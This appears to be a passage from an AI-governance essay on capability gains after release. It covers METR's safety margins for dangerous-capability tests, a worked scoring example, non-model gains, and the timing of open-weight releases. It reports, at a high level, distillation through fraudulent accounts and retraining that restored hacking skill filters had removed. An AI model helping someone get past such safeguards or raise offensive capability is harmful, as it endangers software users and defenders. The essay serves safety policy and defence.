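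This may already have happened on a large scale. According to Forkast, the White House accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable in this way after Anthropic had complained publicly about some 24,000 fraudulent accounts. So large a number suggests that a provider can detect the practice but can't easily stop it by closing accounts one by one.

If Anthropic's filters kept hacking skill out of Kimi K3, as The Decoder suggested, the protection was brief. About three months after K3's release, Moonshot's further training had raised the score on the company's own test from 33% to 81%, even with security data removed. A good general programmer may already have most of the skills needed for hacking, and a filter can't block all programming answers without making the model useless.

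Vetted access gives better protection than public access because fewer people can collect the model's answers and the provider knows who they are. But it protects only abilities that the public version doesn't show.

### METR's safety margin

A threshold based on a model's current score does not account for improvement after release. In an example protocol for testing dangerous abilities, METR suggested leaving a safety margin between the score and the level considered dangerous. The margin should cover improvements the developer makes before the next test and those outsiders make, particularly if they steal the weights.

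In 2024 METR roughly estimated the size of these improvements by testing several versions of GPT-4 in a simple scaffold. The 195 tasks were fairly easy, such as building a small web server or repairing a faulty one. The version that OpenAI had not yet trained to follow instructions solved about 5% of them, and the June 2023 version solved about 30%. METR puts the gain at 26 percentage points, comparable to the difference between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.

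METR then put considerable effort into the scaffold, changing the prompt format and adding better tools for editing files and browsing the web. In the most elaborate version, GPT-4 proposed eight actions at each step, and a second model, trained on nearly 9,000 human ratings, picked the best. The score rose by only 8 more points, to 38%, and the increase was not statistically significant.

This suggests that outsiders have trouble dramatically improving a model that its developer has already trained well for agent work. But it doesn't show that 8 points is a safe margin. Few of the tasks involved dangerous abilities, which may have more room for improvement because developers may have put less effort into them. METR also could train GPT-4 only through OpenAI's restricted service, whereas someone with the weights could train it however they liked. On the other hand, METR may have exaggerated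 the gains by choosing tasks of a difficulty likely to show differences between agents.

The measured score also depends on the starting scaffold. Two public agents, AutoGPT and one based on LangChain, did noticeably worse than METR's simplest scaffold with the same model. A developer that tested its model in either agent would start from too low a score, and switching to a better scaffold might use up the whole margin.

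### A worked example

Let *S* be the model's score in the best scaffold the testers have, *T* the danger threshold, and *G* the largest gain they want to allow for. The model passes if *S* + *G* < *T*. The difficult part is deciding what period *G* should cover.

Suppose a model counts as dangerous if it scores 75 or more on a test. It scores 60 now, and new scaffolds will probably add about 10 points before the next test in three months. For a hosted release, the developer plans for a score of 70, so the model passes by 5 points. For an open release, the developer also has to allow for scaffolds that appear years later and for training by users. If those add another 8 and 6 points, the planned score is 84 and the model fails.

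| | Hosted release | Open release |
|---|---|---|
| Score today | 60 | 60 |
| New scaffolds before the next test | 10 | 10 |
| Scaffolds after that | Covered by retesting | 8 |
| Further training by users | Not possible without the weights | 6 |
| Score to plan for | 70 | 84 |
| Result with a danger line of 75 | Passes | Fails |

Three months later, the developer of the hosted model retests it with the best new public scaffold, and it scores 67. Another likely gain of 10 would take it to 77, so the model no longer passes. The developer can strengthen the filters or limit access to vetted users while the model is still 8 points below the line. If the weights were public, the same test would provide only a warning, because the developer could not impose these controls on downloaded copies.

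The 10 points are only the likely gain, so the actual gain could be larger. A provider that can withdraw a model can accept some chance that its margin is too small, as long as it retests often and acts quickly. A developer that publishes weights can't withdraw them, so it has to choose a margin that the gain is very unlikely ever to exceed.

Nobody knows how large that margin should be. Eli and Joel, working for SaferAI, an organisation that assesses AI risks, tried to estimate how fast such gains build up. They concluded that the data were insufficient and that researchers would need new experiments on dangerous abilities. The 24 points in the example may not be excessive. If the Qwen3.6-27B result is genuine, a private scaffold raised that model 13 points above its developer's score in about four months, without changing the weights.

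### Beyond testing the model

Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that governments and companies rely too heavily on testing a model before release. They use the term "non-model gains" for improvements that don't come from a better base model, and describe three main kinds:

- inference gains, from spending more computing power each time someone uses the model
- systems gains, from scaffolds, tools and specialised training
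- asset gains, from combining the model with something few people have, such as a government's list of undisclosed software flaws

Using more tokens at inference can shrink a closed model's lead, as scaffolds can. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

Goemans and colleagues consider the objection that the base model still limits what scaffolding can achieve, and they accept that many of the best-known scaffold successes used leading models. They answer that the weakest models people can easily get are improving, so more people can do dangerous things even if the most advanced abilities still require the best models. They want to keep model testing and add to it. Good scaffolds differ little in most recent comparisons, which supports keeping the tests, because a model's results in one good scaffold are usually fairly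 close to what it can do in another.

One proposal is for developers to keep testing their models after release. They would watch agent leaderboards, research papers and sites such as GitHub, and retest when a promising technique appeared. Another is to ask what someone with given resources could get from a model in a given time, instead of what the model can do at most, since the first question is easier to test. A government could ask what two skilled programmers with $10,000 could achieve in a month, and set a separate limit for what a state could do.

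Another proposal is to assess whole systems. If a company sells an agent that is much more capable than the model inside it, the company would test the agent and add its own safeguards. This would suit a commercial product that searches for security flaws, but it would help much less with a free scaffold that volunteers maintain, because nobody controls how people use it.

Cloud companies might be able to do more. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page lists 2.8 trillion weights, far too many for an ordinary computer, so many users will rent the hardware. A cloud provider could check customers' identities and look for signs of misuse or unusual computing patterns. Goemans and colleagues warn that privacy law, cost and technical problems could prevent many of these checks, and nobody has studied their feasibility in depth. The checks would also miss smaller models such as Qwen3.6-27B, which fits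 on one workstation.

### What defenders do with the delay

All of these controls eventually fail, so their value depends on what happens before then. AISI describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as preparation time for defenders. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei makes a similar point about slowing AI development, writing that "we must make wise use of the time we gain."

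The PHP flaws of October 2026 were repaired 197 days after Mythos Preview was announced, and 126 of those days passed before anyone reported that one of the flaws could give an attacker control of a server. GLM-5.3's weights were due 17 days after that report, which left PHP's developers very little time even if they had started at once. Users would still have had to install the repair.

Faster searching alone would not have solved this, because work on one of the flaws had stalled repeatedly since 2024. Most of the money Anthropic promised in April was usage credits. Maintainers can use these to write repairs as well as find flaws, but someone still has to check, approve and release each repair. During a head start, paying another maintainer for a widely used project may help more than another search.

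Defenders can also reduce the number of machines that depend on a quick repair. They can replace software that no longer gets updates, turn on automatic updates and limit what an intruder can reach from one compromised server. These measures help against any attacker, whatever model or scaffold they use, and keep working after the delay ends. Goemans and colleagues recommend this kind of preparation, which they call societal resilience, because other controls may fail or take years to build.

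### Would safe margins block nearly every open release?

A developer of open-weight models could object that no one can predict the scaffolds people will build over a model's lifetime, so a cautious regulator would keep widening the margin until almost no model passed. The public would then lose the benefits of open weights. For example, AISI mentions that the developer can't change or withdraw an open-weight model once people depend on it.

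The objection is strongest for the most capable models. In the worked example, an open-weight model would have to score below 51 to pass, although the danger line is 75. Kimi K3.1 Pro solves 81% of Moonshot's exploit tasks, so a regulator who set a strict limit on that test might reject the model even without applying a margin.

The margin applies only to dangerous abilities. A small model for translation or legal drafting may be so far below the threshold in hacking and biology that a 24-point margin makes no difference. Most open releases are not close to the best models in any dangerous field, and a brief test could clear them.

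For models nearer the line, a developer could offer hosted access for several months before publishing the weights. This would replace part of the guessed margin with a measurement. Suppose a model scores 55. Adding the full margin of 24 brings it to 79, which fails. If six months of public use produced no scaffold that took the model above 58, the developer could replace the first allowance of 10 points with the observed 3. The total would fall to 72, and the developer could publish the weights. Moonshot allowed at most 12 days between offering K3.1 Pro as a hosted model and publishing its weights, and Z.ai planned two weeks for GLM-5.3. Those periods are long enough for a safety check but too short to learn what thousands of users can build.

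A developer that waits loses some of its advantage over competitors, and a developer in another country may not wait at all. Moonshot's rule avoids this problem by comparing a new model with existing ones. According to Maier, the company says it does not want open weights to push hacking ability beyond what already exists, and that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. DeepSeek V4.1-Flash also scored higher than K3.1 Pro on Moonshot's test, so blocking K3.1 Pro alone would probably have achieved little.

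A rule like Moonshot's lets many more models through, but it has no upper limit. Each time closed models improve, developers may publish the weights of more capable models, however dangerous those are. The rule also treats a closed model with filters and monitoring as equivalent to published weights without them. A fixed danger threshold with a margin would block some releases that turn out to be harmless, but Moonshot's rule would permit the release of any ability that closed models have had for three months.
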